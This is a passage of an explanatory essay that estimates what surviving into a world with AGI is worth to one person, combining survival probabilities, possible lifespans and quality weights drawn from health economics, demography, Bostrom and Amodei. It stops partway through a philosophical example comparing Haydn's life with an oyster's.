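# Is it good to survive into a world with AGI? How the length, the quality and the worst cases of such a life decide its value

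## What is being valued, and how is it calculated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Here the term also covers superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, which many researchers expect to follow. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does not define the terms more exactly because his argument does not depend on exact definitions. A calculation of one person's prospects does not depend on them either.

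A person alive today may live to see AGI arrive. They might then live far longer than any human has so far, since AI could speed up medicine enough to stop people ageing. AGI might also kill them, or leave them alive in a world where they would be better off dead. An existing person's post-AGI life is the part of their life that comes after AGI arrives. Whether it is good to survive into that world depends on what their post-AGI life is worth on average, over all the ways it could turn out.

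A pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, "ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI", wrote that a perfectly selfish person has reason to avoid everyday risks of dying before AGI only if the expected value of a post-AGI life is positive, and that a high enough probability of terrible outcomes could make it negative. The expected value depends on the length of that life, which the author thought could be billions of years, and on its value per unit of time, which could be very positive or very negative.

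The author used the example of a day's skiing, which carries a risk of about one micromort, or a one-in-a-million chance of death. The decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced this unit for comparing small risks. For someone who expects to live a million years after AGI, in a world better than today's, a day's skiing reduces expected life by about one year, which is more than the skiing was worth to the author.

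Accident figures roughly support the estimate of one micromort. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported 0.58 deaths per million skier visits in the United States in 2023-24, a ten-year low, and about one per million in Colorado. Much of that gap arises because the ski industry leaves medical events out of its national tally. Six of Colorado's fifteen known deaths were medical events, and without them the state's rate falls to about 0.64. The industry counted 50 deaths in the following season, according to The Durango Herald, and KSL's *How big was the 2024-25 ski season?* put visits at 61.5 million, or about 0.8 micromorts per visit.

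### Measuring the length and quality of a life

The length of a post-AGI life depends on the annual hazard, the chance of dying in a given year. If the hazard stays constant, expected remaining life is one divided by the hazard, so a person with a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying each year can expect to live another 1,000 years. This calculation applies once medicine has stopped ageing, because in ordinary lives the hazard climbs steeply with age. Bostrom applies it to the death rate of healthy young adults and gets about 1,400 years.

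Each year also gets a quality weight, a number that measures how good the year is for the person living it. A year with a weight above zero is worth having, and a year with a weight below zero is worse than not living it. At the zero point, living the year and not living it are equally good.

Health economists already multiply the length of a life by its quality. They measure the result in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which the National Health Service in England uses to decide which treatments to fund. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, illustrated the method with an invented patient named Helen in an August 2026 briefing. Her illness gives her a quality weight of 0.61, so three more years without treatment come to 1.83 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.97 and lets her live for five years gives her 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02.

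Negative weights are routine in this work. The German scale used in *Tisagenlecleucel yields superior patient-reported health-related quality of life* (2026), a comparison of two lymphoma treatments, assigns 1 to perfect health, 0 to death and −0.661 to the worst state. A year in the worst state therefore cancels out about eight months of perfect health.

Applying the method to life after AGI requires two changes. First, the medical scale stops at 1 because no patient can be better than fully healthy, but a post-AGI year might be much better than a healthy year now and so deserve a weight of 2 or more. Second, the medical weights reflect what the general public thinks of various states of health. When valuing one person's prospects, the weight should reflect how good the year is for that person overall, not just their health.

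A life is worse than death if its remaining years have a negative total value for the person living it. Some of those years may be good, as long as the bad ones outweigh them. Writers often mention such lives together with s-risks (suffering risks), a different concept that refers to risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering* defines that scale as suffering that vastly exceeds all that has existed on Earth so far, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) uses suffering that is significant relative to all expected future suffering.

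Neither definition measures the risk to a particular person. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. That is an s-risk, yet only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, so someone who landed in that future at random would have almost nothing to fear. Many of the potential victims do not exist yet. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, writes of large numbers of future beings, possibly including digital minds. Conversely, a single survivor kept alive in misery for a century has a life worse than death but does not noticeably change a cosmic total. The LessWrong comment that s-risks could turn the expected value negative is therefore imprecise, because the relevant risk for a person's own expected value is the chance that they themselves will live a life worse than death.

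### The formula and a worked case

Put together, the expected value of a post-AGI life is:

V = S × (p₁L₁q₁ + p₂L₂q₂ + … + pₙLₙqₙ)

S is the person's chance of living until AGI arrives. Each possible outcome after that has a probability p, a length L in years and an average quality weight q. The probabilities are conditional on the person living until AGI arrives, and they add up to 1. V is measured in quality-adjusted years.

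Someone might have a 0.9 chance of reaching AGI and a 0.6 chance of surviving it once there. If survivors live for 1,000 years on average at a quality of 1, and nobody gets a bad life, then V = 0.9 × (0.6 × 1,000 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) = 540 quality-adjusted years. This figure averages two very different outcomes, no post-AGI life (46% likely) and an extremely long one (54% likely).

The two probabilities are close to those in an earlier post by ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. The author, born in 2001 and living in the United States, simulated their own future many times, using American life tables, 2023 forecasts of when AGI would arrive and their own fairly pessimistic estimate of the danger. The author died before AGI in 10% of the runs, was killed by AGI in 35% and survived it in 55%. In this simulation, someone who lives until AGI arrives therefore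 has about a 0.61 chance of surviving it.

That simulation also divides the survivors into groups, which shows what summing over outcomes adds. The probabilities below are the author's and already include the chance of reaching AGI. The years are round numbers for illustration, and each has a quality of 1.

| Outcome | Probability | Years after AGI | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% | 0 | 0 |
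| Dies from AGI | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% | 50 | 5.5 |
| Survives AGI, but dies before ageing is solved | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% | 1,000 | 430 |

The total is about 436 years, a fifth less than 540, because some survivors now have lives of ordinary length. Almost 99% of the total comes from the last row. A long outcome affects the total far more than short ones do, even when it is far from certain, and this would also be true if its weight were negative.

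The probabilities are judgements, and reasonable people would choose different ones. When the author reran the model with AGI arriving later and a 15% chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived in 2023, falling to 1% by 2060, the chance of dying from AGI dropped to between 1% and 4% for most people.

A day's skiing, at one micromort, takes away a millionth of V, so the person with 540 expected years loses a little under five hours. Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life of people today without superintelligence, and a millionth of that is 21 minutes. The LessWrong example's figure of a full year is right if the person's V is a million years, with the chance of an early death already averaged in. If a million years is what they expect once they have survived AGI, and their chance of surviving it is 54%, they lose about half a year.

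If V is negative, the price of skiing changes sign too, and this reason for caution disappears. The person's life could still be worth protecting, because V covers only the years after AGI. It leaves out the value of the years before and everything the person's life means to other people.

Multiplying years by quality also brings in assumptions from health economics, which *Annexe 3* (2020), a British government research paper on valuing life-years, sets out. One is risk neutrality, which means that an even chance of 25 years or 1 year in full health is worth the same as 13 years for certain. Another is that people trade years for health in constant proportion, so someone who would give up one year in ten for better health would also give up 100 in 1,000. A third is that the value of a period does not depend on what comes before or after it, so a bad decade counts the same at the start of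 a life as at the end. Researchers have found that people depart from all three when thinking about lives of normal length, and no experiment can check the assumptions over a thousand years.

Someone who lives for many centuries may change so much that they can hardly be called the same person, and it is even less clear whether a digital copy of a mind would be the original person. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* does not address this problem, and the formula credits every year to the person who is alive now.

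### Why death counts as zero

Death adds nothing to the sum because the sum counts years, and a person whom AGI kills has none left. The sum already includes the harm of death as lost years. If AGI carried no danger, the person in the worked case could expect 900 years, and the 0.4 chance of dying from it takes away 360 of them. A further penalty would count those years twice. Bostrom treats death in the same way. In his simplest model, a launch kills everyone with some probability, and the new, longer life expectancy is multiplied only by the probability of survival. He also gives life after AGI a positive weight throughout, so no outcome in that model is worse than dying.

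Zero is the right value for death only if death is final and nothing good or bad happens to people afterwards. Some people pay to have their brains preserved in the hope that death is not final. Zero also leaves out the experience of dying, so a slow and painful catastrophe would need its own entry in the calculation, with a short duration and a strongly negative weight.

Some people will object that death is bad in itself, not only because of what it takes away. They could enter a negative number for it. But survivors of AGI will also die eventually if their risk of death never falls to zero, so the same number would appear in nearly every row of the table and make little difference to the comparison. It would matter more if dying early is worse than dying late for some reason other than the lost years.

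Counting death as zero also makes the sum depend on where the scale puts its zero point. A year not lived and a year lived at a weight of zero both contribute nothing, so zero has to be the point where the two are equally good for the person. A misplaced zero hardly matters for a very good life. If every weight is 0.1 too high, 1,000 years at a quality of 1 are worth 900 instead of 1,000. But for a life that is barely worth living, the same mistake can hide a loss. With 1,000 years at 0.05, the calculation gives a gain of 50 when the correct result is a loss of 50.

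### One person, everyone alive, and humanity's future

V concerns only whether a particular person gains by living to see AGI and surviving it. *Prudential implications of the most important century*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this self-interested question separately from the moral ones. Its main conclusion is that extra years of life expectancy are immensely valuable now, because they raise the chance of still being alive when people achieve immortality.

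Whether AGI is good for people now alive is a separate question, because it requires a comparison with a world that never builds AGI. Suppose AGI kills 40% of people and gives everyone else 60 more years instead of the 40 they would have had. Surviving is plainly good for those who do, but people can expect only 0.6 × 60 = 36 more years at launch, four fewer than without AGI, so AGI is bad for them on average. The answer also varies by person. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what they do for people who exist, and points out that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait longer for a safer one.

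Humanity's future as a whole includes everyone who might ever live. ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI calculates that lowering the chance that AGI kills everyone by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people alive. For someone who also cares about later generations, the same reduction is worth a millionth of the whole long-term future. The interests of the living can conflict with the value of that future. ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI considers how humanity might survive AGI but never cure ageing, and one possibility is that people choose to replace the humans then alive with something they consider more valuable. If they were right, the future would be good, but the people replaced would have no part in it.

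Most people care about both themselves and others, and the LessWrong comment allows for this. Someone who works on AI safety and loves skiing might do well to accept the small risk of death from skiing, if the pleasure makes them better at work that raises everybody's chance of surviving AGI.

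## How long could a life after AGI last?

Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years for a life without ageing comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. About 0.05% to 0.08% of them die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. At a constant 0.07%, expected remaining life is 1/0.0007, or a little over 1,400 years. A rate of 0.05% gives 2,000 years, and 0.08% gives 1,250.

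The division works because a person's expected remaining life is the sum of their chances of being alive in each future year. With a constant annual hazard h, the chance of living another t years is very close to e^(−ht), and these chances add up to 1/h.

Most people would die before reaching the average lifespan. If the average were 1,400 years, half would be dead after about 970 years (the average multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693). About 7% would die in the first century, and about 12% would live past 3,000 years. The risk of death would not rise with age, so a person who had already lived for 900 years could still expect another 1,400.

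Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many infections, accidents and suicides. People with a thousand years to lose might also take fewer risks. But today's death rate among young people in rich countries depends on peace and working hospitals, and the figure assumes that both will last for more than a millennium.

When a commenter objected that Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million or a billion years instead of 1,400, Bostrom conceded that the number was "picked somewhat arbitrarily". He had wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even if AGI is quite likely to kill everyone, and 1,400 years is enough for that. The figure is best read as an estimate of how long people would live if ageing stopped and nothing else changed.

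### Risks that everyone shares

Death rates from peaceful years leave out rare events that kill many people at once, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. A life expectancy of 1,400 years corresponds to an annual risk of death of about 0.07%. Small annual risks can be added together, so if such catastrophes add another 0.1% a year, the total rises to about 0.17% and life expectancy falls to about 580 years.

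The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction, or 9.5% over a century. *How much should we value life?*, by the programmer Zerner (2021), quotes this figure along with several higher ones. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. But his estimate includes the danger from AI, which is already counted as a separate outcome in valuing a post-AGI life. All these numbers are judgements, and Zerner points out that they leave out wars and pandemics that kill a particular person without ending humanity.

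Medicine cannot raise life expectancy above the limit set by risks that everyone shares. Even if doctors and engineers removed every other cause of death, people would still live an average of only 1,000 years with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe. To expect a million years, a person would need a total risk of death of one in a million per year, a thousand times lower than the 0.1% that the Stern Review assumes for extinction alone.

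AGI could raise or lower this risk. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons, but he also warns that AI systems on the way to AGI could spread the ability to make such weapons. Whether the risk keeps falling matters a great deal. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the hazards of all future centuries total only 0.2. A person would then have about an 82% chance (e^(−0.2)) of never dying from a shared catastrophe, however long they lived.

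### From decades to billions of years

In the shortest scenario, people survive AGI but still age. Bostrom's baseline of 40 more years is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also considers a case in which AGI adds only 20 years to this, perhaps because medicine never treats the underlying processes of ageing. Such medicine may have a hard limit. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a review of longevity research, cites an estimate that the body would fail at 120 to 150 years of age even in ideal conditions.

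If medicine stops ageing, people could still die from accidents and violence, but no longer from disease or age. A book quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?* calls this medical immortality. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years roughly fits this scenario, but it is slightly low because it is based on the death rate of young adults, some of whom die of disease. If safer transport and better emergency care then cut the remaining deaths to a tenth, life expectancy rises to 14,000 years, unless shared catastrophes impose a lower limit.

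Mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a computer, would go further. Bostrom mentions that regular backup copies could then make lives vastly longer. If a restored copy really is the same person, someone whose running copy was destroyed in an accident would lose only the time since their last backup. Nearly all the remaining risk of death would come from disasters that affected many people and destroyed every copy at once, or from political decisions by whoever controlled the computers to stop running them.

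Physics sets the final limit on how long a life could last. The Sun is growing brighter and will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, though people who could leave would have longer. Dario Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that computers must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit of information they erase, so uploaded minds would still need energy.

The table gives a probability for each scenario, assuming the person has already survived AGI. The probabilities and the last two lengths are round numbers chosen for illustration.

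| Scenario | Expected years | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing continues | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Ageing solved | 1,400 | 40% | 560 |
| Other deaths also cut to a tenth | 14,000 | 15% | 2,100 |
| Uploading with backups | 1 million | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| Only physical limits remain | 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 million |

The average is about 1.05 million years, but 95% of it comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Doubling that chance would nearly double the average, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a thousand from two in a thousand. Yet this person has an 80% chance of being in one of the first two scenarios, where life expectancy is 1,400 years or less.

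The same thing happens when someone is unsure about the hazard itself. Suppose they think 0.1% and 0.001% a year are equally likely. Their life expectancy is the average of 1,000 and 100,000 years, or 50,500. If they instead averaged the two hazards and divided 1 by the result, they would get about 1,980 years, which is far too low.

Zerner's estimate depends on a long scenario in the same way. He notes that even a 10% chance of living 100,000 years gives an expectation of 10,000 years. His own inputs are a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence, a 60% chance that it turns out well and 100,000 years of life if it does, which give 54,000 expected years. He also tries a pessimistic set of 10%, 10% and 10,000 years, which gives 100 expected years. He considers lifespans from 100 years to a trillion before choosing 100,000, and he rejects infinity because any chance of an infinite life would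 make the whole expectation infinite.

These averages are therefore poor guides to what will probably happen to a person. They matter for decisions only if someone is willing to let remote chances of extremely long lives outweigh everything else, and that willingness depends partly on whether the extra years stay valuable.

### Would AGI end ageing?

Every scenario after the first requires a treatment for ageing or a way to live without a biological body. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made one of the best-known forecasts that AI could transform medicine this much. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his main prediction, that such systems would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into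 5 to 10.

Amodei's argument starts from his estimate that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and that AI could supply those researchers.

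Amodei then applies this to lifespan. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, he points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". He repeated the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he said that if lifespan would otherwise double in 100 years, and AI can do a century's work in biology in 5 to 10, then lifespan might double in 5 to 10 years. Amodei sells the technology he describes, and he acknowledges in the essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits.

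Even if he is right, a 40-year-old who lives to 150 has 110 years left, less than a tenth of Bostrom's figure of 1,400. The trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the rise came from preventing early deaths rather than slowing ageing.

Life expectancy in rich countries rose by about 30 years over the twentieth century, first because fewer children died and later because older people lived longer. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), the demographer Jay Olshansky and his colleagues argue against expecting this trend to continue. They studied Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, among them Japan, Sweden and Australia, and found that the gains slowed from 1990 to 2019. According to a summary in the German sports-medicine journal sportärztezeitung, the study puts the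 upper limits for survival to 100 at 15% of women and 5% of men. William Mair, a biologist interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), adds that average life expectancy rose over the period but maximum lifespan did not. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and others had predicted the slowdown in 1990.

The gains get harder because adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age. If doctors halved the death rate at every age, a person of 68 would have the risk that a person of 60 has now, and people would live about eight years longer. Each further halving would add about another eight years. To add 75 years this way, doctors would have to cut death rates at every age more than 600-fold. Slowing or stopping the doubling has a much larger effect, so Bostrom can reach 1,400 years by holding the death rate at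 a level that young adults already have.

Olshansky and his colleagues say their conclusion applies unless medicine can considerably slow the biological processes of ageing, which is what believers in a long post-AGI life expect. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024), a reply from Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longevity research, argues that past trends show what medicine achieves by treating the symptoms of ageing, and that an industry aimed at the causes should do much better. It admits that none of the new therapies had reached widespread clinical use, so nobody knew how well they would work.

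The best evidence that ageing can be slowed comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of extending life, describes how researchers nearly doubled a worm's lifespan by silencing a single gene. Others have cleared senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and release inflammatory signals, or partly reprogrammed old cells to a younger state. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, Blagosklonny (2021) argues that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan, since restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin all extend it. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet put such treatments into practice in humans.

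People may be much harder to treat than worms. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, an ethics paper co-written by a cancer biologist, expresses doubt that doctors could reprogramme cells throughout the body without serious side effects, because the body's systems are so interdependent. The oldest person on record died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has lived as long since. The animal results make a treatment for ageing plausible, and the demographic evidence doesn't rule one out. Estimating how likely AGI is to find one requires judging how much of the difficulty comes from a shortage of good research.

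### Discovering, testing and delivering a treatment

Finding a treatment would not immediately save anyone. Amodei himself rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days, because cells and animals take time to grow. Experiments can take weeks on cells and months on animals, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Superintelligence would also still need data that nobody has collected yet.

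Treatments for ageing are especially slow to test. A trial that waited to see whether people lived to 150 would last longer than a normal human life. Researchers would have to use early signs, such as changes in the blood, and show that these signs predict a longer life. Some side effects might appear only after decades. AGI could shorten the process by finding ways to replace animal experiments with experiments on cells in a dish, or by helping to reform clinical trials. Amodei expects AI to get around many such obstacles over time, though not the laws of physics.

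Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would quickly reduce the world's death rate, partly because new treatments need still more time to reach people worldwide after their trials end. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a treatment came into worldwide use ten years after AGI arrived, about 620 million people would die in between at today's rate, roughly one in thirteen of those now alive.

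The delay matters most to old people. Over a 20-year wait, a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country would have a small chance of dying, while few 80-year-olds would live to see the treatment. ImmortalityOrDeathByAGI gives a 1% chance of dying during this wait for someone born in 2001, and the chance would be much higher for someone born in 1945.

People may not have to wait for a complete cure. In *Escape Velocity*, Aubrey de Grey (2004) agrees with the bioethicist Leon Kass, a critic of life extension, that modest successes often lead to advances far beyond what anyone expected. The title refers to the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. Someone with 20 years left might get a treatment that adds 15 and live to receive a better one. After more than two decades the idea is still untested in people, but it implies that the pace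 of research matters more than the strength of any single drug.

### Who would get the extra years?

An average can hide very unequal lives. If 1% of people lived for another 136,000 years and everyone else for 40, the average would still be about 1,400. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper asked why everyone should expect to benefit, since rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves. The commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get 1,400 years. That would raise average life expectancy across eight billion people from 40 years to about 40.0005, a gain of about four and a half hours.

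That is an extreme case, and there are reasons to expect wider access. AGI could make treatments cheap to produce, and governments that already pay to treat the diseases of old age would save money by preventing them. But access to medicine is very uneven today. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, and he accepts that expensive longevity treatments would be unlikely to make much difference worldwide.

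Individuals should therefore estimate how long they would live using their own chance of getting the treatment. A person with a 90% chance of receiving it, who would otherwise live for 40 more years, can expect 1,264 years after surviving AGI. With a 10% chance, they can expect 176 years, but most people in that position won't get the treatment and will live only the 40 years.

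## Is a life twice as long worth twice as much?

The simplest answer is yes. If each good year adds as much value as the one before, the 1,400 years that Bostrom expects people to live without ageing are worth 35 times as much as the 40 years they now have left on average. The formula for V relies on this linear view because it multiplies years by quality.

Bostrom doubts that most people value their lives in proportion to length. He observes that few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails, and that they might refuse even if the prize included an extra $10,000 or an extra year. Someone who valued a life twice as long twice as much would be indifferent to the original flip and would accept it with either bonus.

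A life twice as long might be worth less than twice as much for two reasons. Extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many, just as an extra $100 is worth less to a rich person. Or people may care less about things that are further in the future. These two reasons have very different effects on the value of extremely long lives.

### Diminishing returns

To model the first reason, Bostrom raises the amount of life to a power below 1. Studies in health economics typically put this power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74 as his middle value (economists call this a curvature of 0.26). A life 35 times as long is then worth 35^0.74, or about 14 times as much. With a power of 0.65 it is worth about 10 times as much, and with 0.85 about 21 times. These figures show the effect of diminishing returns alone, whereas his own models also discount years for being far in the future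 before applying the power.

If the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74, doubling a life makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of heads before flipping the coin. At even odds, someone with 40 years left would accept if heads gave them 102. Many people would surely still refuse. Either the value of extra years diminishes faster than the studies found, or people dread dying now for reasons besides the lost years, such as leaving young children behind.

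The shape of the curve matters too. Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, on which extra life adds less and less as the total approaches a ceiling. If we apply his settings to undiscounted years, 40 years count as 37, 1,400 years count as 249, and no life counts as more than 250. The long life is then worth less than seven times as much as the short one. He prefers the power curve, which has no ceiling, because it usually fits people's choices better. But we can't tell from ordinary lifespans whether the value of a life reaches a ceiling after several centuries.

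How to treat lives worse than death is even less clear. If each bad year adds less harm than the last, the power curve is mirrored below zero, and 1,400 years at a quality of −1 are about 14 times as bad as 40 such years. The exponential curve instead gets steeper below zero, so each bad year adds more harm than the last, and 1,400 years at −1 are about 270 times as bad as 1,400 years at +1 are good. Someone who accepted this would rather die now than take a 99.6% chance of the good life with a 0.4% chance of the bad one. Diminishing returns to good years therefore don't limit the harm of a long bad life unless suffering has diminishing returns too.

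### Discounting distant years

A discount rate represents the second reason for refusing the coin flip. It lowers the value of each year by a fixed percentage compared with the year before, and Bostrom's middle rate is 3%. The rate here measures only pure time preference, or caring less about something because it will happen later. It excludes the risk of dying before then, which the annual hazard already covers.

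With a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3% a year, a life is worth 1/(hazard + 0.03) discounted years. Someone who can expect another 40 years has a hazard of 0.025, which gives 1/0.055, or about 18.2 discounted years. A life expectancy of 1,400 years gives about 32.6, roughly 14 more. An endless life, with a hazard of zero, gives 1/0.03, or about 33.3, which is less than one discounted year more than a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

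When future years are discounted this heavily, the value of a life depends much more on its quality than on its length. Forty more years at twice today's quality are worth 36 discounted years, which is more than an endless life at today's quality is worth. A lower discount rate makes that endless life worth more, but its value stays finite. It is worth 67 discounted years at a rate of 1.5%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.

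The two adjustments differ most for someone who is unsure how long they will live, such as the person in the earlier example with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a life expectancy of a billion years. The last three columns show each scenario's share of the total value of that person's prospects.

| Expected years | Probability | Linear | Power of 0.74 | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
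| 60 | 40% | 0.002% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 1,400 | 40% | 0.05% | 1.4% | 46% |
| 14,000 | 15% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 18% |
| 1 million | 4.9% | 4.7% | 22% | 6% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 95% | 74% | 0.1% |

Even with diminishing returns, where value rises as lifespan to the power of 0.74, almost three-quarters of the value comes from the one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous lifespan. Discounting reduces that share to almost nothing, so the total depends mainly on the likely scenarios. Anyone who doesn't want remote chances to dominate the total needs discounting, a ceiling on the value of a life or some other reason to ignore tiny probabilities, because these diminishing returns are not enough.

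### Discounting one's own suffering

Discounting shrinks long bad lives by the same formula. At a rate of 3%, an endless life at a quality of −1 is worth −33.3, however terrible endless suffering seems. If a person's possible good and bad lives are equally long, discounting shrinks both equally, so it doesn't change which outweighs the other. If the bad lives are much longer, it can. Suppose someone has a 99% chance of a good life with an expectancy of 1,000 years and a 1% chance of an equally intense bad life with an expectancy of a million. Without discounting, their prospects are worth 990 − 10,000 = −9,010 years. At 3%, they are worth about +32.

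Whether the reversal is justified depends on whether it is rational to care less about one's own suffering because it is far away. At a 3% annual discount rate, a year of agony a century from now counts for as much as 18 days of agony today, so a person who discounted at this rate would choose the year in a century over three weeks now. Yet the year of agony would hurt just as much in a century as it would now.

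The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a difference in time alone gives a person no reason to care more about one moment of their life than another. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. If his preference is irrational, then preferences about one's own life can be irrational, and people can't justify caring less about their later years just by saying that they prefer to.

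Everyday impatience doesn't support a discount rate of 3% either. Bostrom gives the example of someone who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. A constant rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the hesitation. People often discount the next few moments steeply and the distant future much less, and they often regret the result.

Pure time preference is therefore an equally weak reason to dismiss a long bad life or a long good one. A person who discounted only the good years would need a further argument for treating good and bad years differently. They would also have to accept that a 2.3% chance of 1,400 undiscounted bad years would cancel out the good life.

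### Is seventy years enough?

Some people think a life is complete after about seventy years, so that dying younger is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that people who die young have been cheated of a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, but on the full cup view a life would still be complete at about seventy.

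The full-cup view limits the value of long good lives but not the harm of long bad ones, since pain hurts as much at age 300 as at 30. For a 40-year-old, a thousand good years would count as roughly 30, while a thousand equally bad years would still count as a thousand. A 3% chance of the bad life would therefore cancel out the good one.

Bostrom replies that people who hold this view confuse age with the problems that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness, pain and the sense of being a burden. These problems explain why someone who is 85 may not want more years, but they would not apply to someone who was healthy and vigorous at 200 and whose friends and family also expected to live for a long time. He adds that many very old people value more life even in today's conditions.

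His evidence comes from *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, in which Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients at four academic medical centres how much of a year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. On average, patients considered 12 months in their current health as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month, although fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. But 6% would trade the whole year for two weeks or less in excellent health.

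The researchers also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients if the patients became unable to. These surrogates expected the patients to give up more time than they were willing to, and a fifth of the surrogates were wrong by at least three months. Asked again a year later, the surviving patients were slightly less willing to give up time.

The study cannot show how a year at 80 compares with a year at 30, because both sides of the trade were months of life after 80. But if more life had been worth nothing to these patients, they would have had no reason to keep those months. The patients willing to give up the least time were also more likely to want resuscitation. The sample left out patients who could not be interviewed or did not understand the question, and some of them may have had worse lives.

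*Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) used answers from a national sample of older Americans, who on average considered 10 years in imperfect health as good as 6.86 years in perfect health. They would have given up almost a third of their time for perfect health, compared with about a fifth in the hospital study.

Tsevat's explanation for the patients' reluctance is that people adapt to illnesses they would once have thought unbearable (Los Angeles Times, *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*). He and his colleagues had earlier asked people with HIV or AIDS a similar question. Many refused to trade time for better health, and their answers stayed stable as the disease progressed. If Tsevat is right, healthy young people who say that 70 years would be plenty are poor judges of what they will want at 90. None of the people surveyed had a youthful body and a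 thousand years ahead of them, so the evidence weakens the full-cup view but doesn't show that extra years never stop adding value.

### The composer and the oyster

Even if extra years always have some value, a few excellent years may be worth more than any number of poor ones. In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a life rich in knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an "oyster-like" life, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. He accepted this conclusion, though he expected some moralists to find it repugnant.

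Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) describes a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth (the passage is reproduced in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*). An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and die at 77. It can also choose the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

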